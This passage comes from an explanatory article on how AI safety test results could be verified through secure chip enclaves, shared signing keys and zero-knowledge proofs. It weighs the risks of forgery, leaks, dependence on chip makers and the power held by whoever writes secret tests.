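People who rely on an enclave no longer have to trust the verifier to report the score truthfully, but they do have to trust the company that made the chip, which was Amazon in the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built. A dishonest verifier can falsify only its own reports, while someone who stole a manufacturer's main signing key could forge genuine-looking results for every verifier that used its chips.

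A manufacturer could also refuse to certify some customers' chips, or a government could order it to. If a law accepted only enclave results, developers using those chips could no longer prove that they complied. Song adds that enclave methods depend on particular GPUs and don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Such a law could favour the makers of the accepted GPUs. Extending the method to Google's chips would create a different problem, because Google also builds frontier models and the evidence about them could come from its own hardware.

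The developer usually owns the building where the test runs, so it has chances to attack the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and suggests tamper-detecting enclosures as an extra defence. Someone then has to inspect the enclosures, as inspectors do at nuclear sites.

Using enclaves from several manufacturers would make forgery harder but leaks more likely, a trade-off that Schnabl and colleagues point out. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking each of three independent enclaves. If readers accept a result only when all three agree, the chance of a forged result falls to 8 in a million. But each enclave holds a copy of the model and the questions, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises to almost 6 per cent. A developer may reasonably refuse to triple the number of places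 from which someone could steal its model.

Several organisations could also share a signing key. If five each held a part and any three could sign together, a thief would have to steal three parts to forge a result. Three organisations could still block every result by refusing to sign. Requiring all five to sign would make forgery harder but would let any one of them block a result. Sharing would suit the key that approves test programs better than the key inside a chip, because the chip has to sign by itself.

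Open designs would let outsiders look for weaknesses and hidden functions. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Harack and colleagues say nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip. This is one reason they favour separate verification devices, which can use older and simpler chips that rival governments could make together.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the dependence on a chip maker, since anyone can check them on an ordinary computer. People relying on the proofs then depend on whoever wrote the proof software. Solberg reports that the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked proof, but that the programs that implement it have only had ordinary testing. If Anthropic used FlashProve to prove claims about its own models, outsiders would need to review those programs or write their own.

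### Authors of the approved tests

Automation could give more power to the people who write the tests. A human verifier might notice that a question was ambiguous or that a harmless answer had been marked as a failure. An enclave would apply the approved scoring rule to every developer with no check for either problem. If regulators accepted only one test program, the people who wrote it would in effect decide what counted as safe.

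Secret questions make this power harder to check, because a test labelled "biological weapons" could also penalise political opinions. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its creators claim, though they admit that these can never be perfect. A regulator could publish the scoring program and let several rival verifiers examine the questions inside an enclave. Each verifier could then report whether the questions matched the label, but could not take a copy to a developer.
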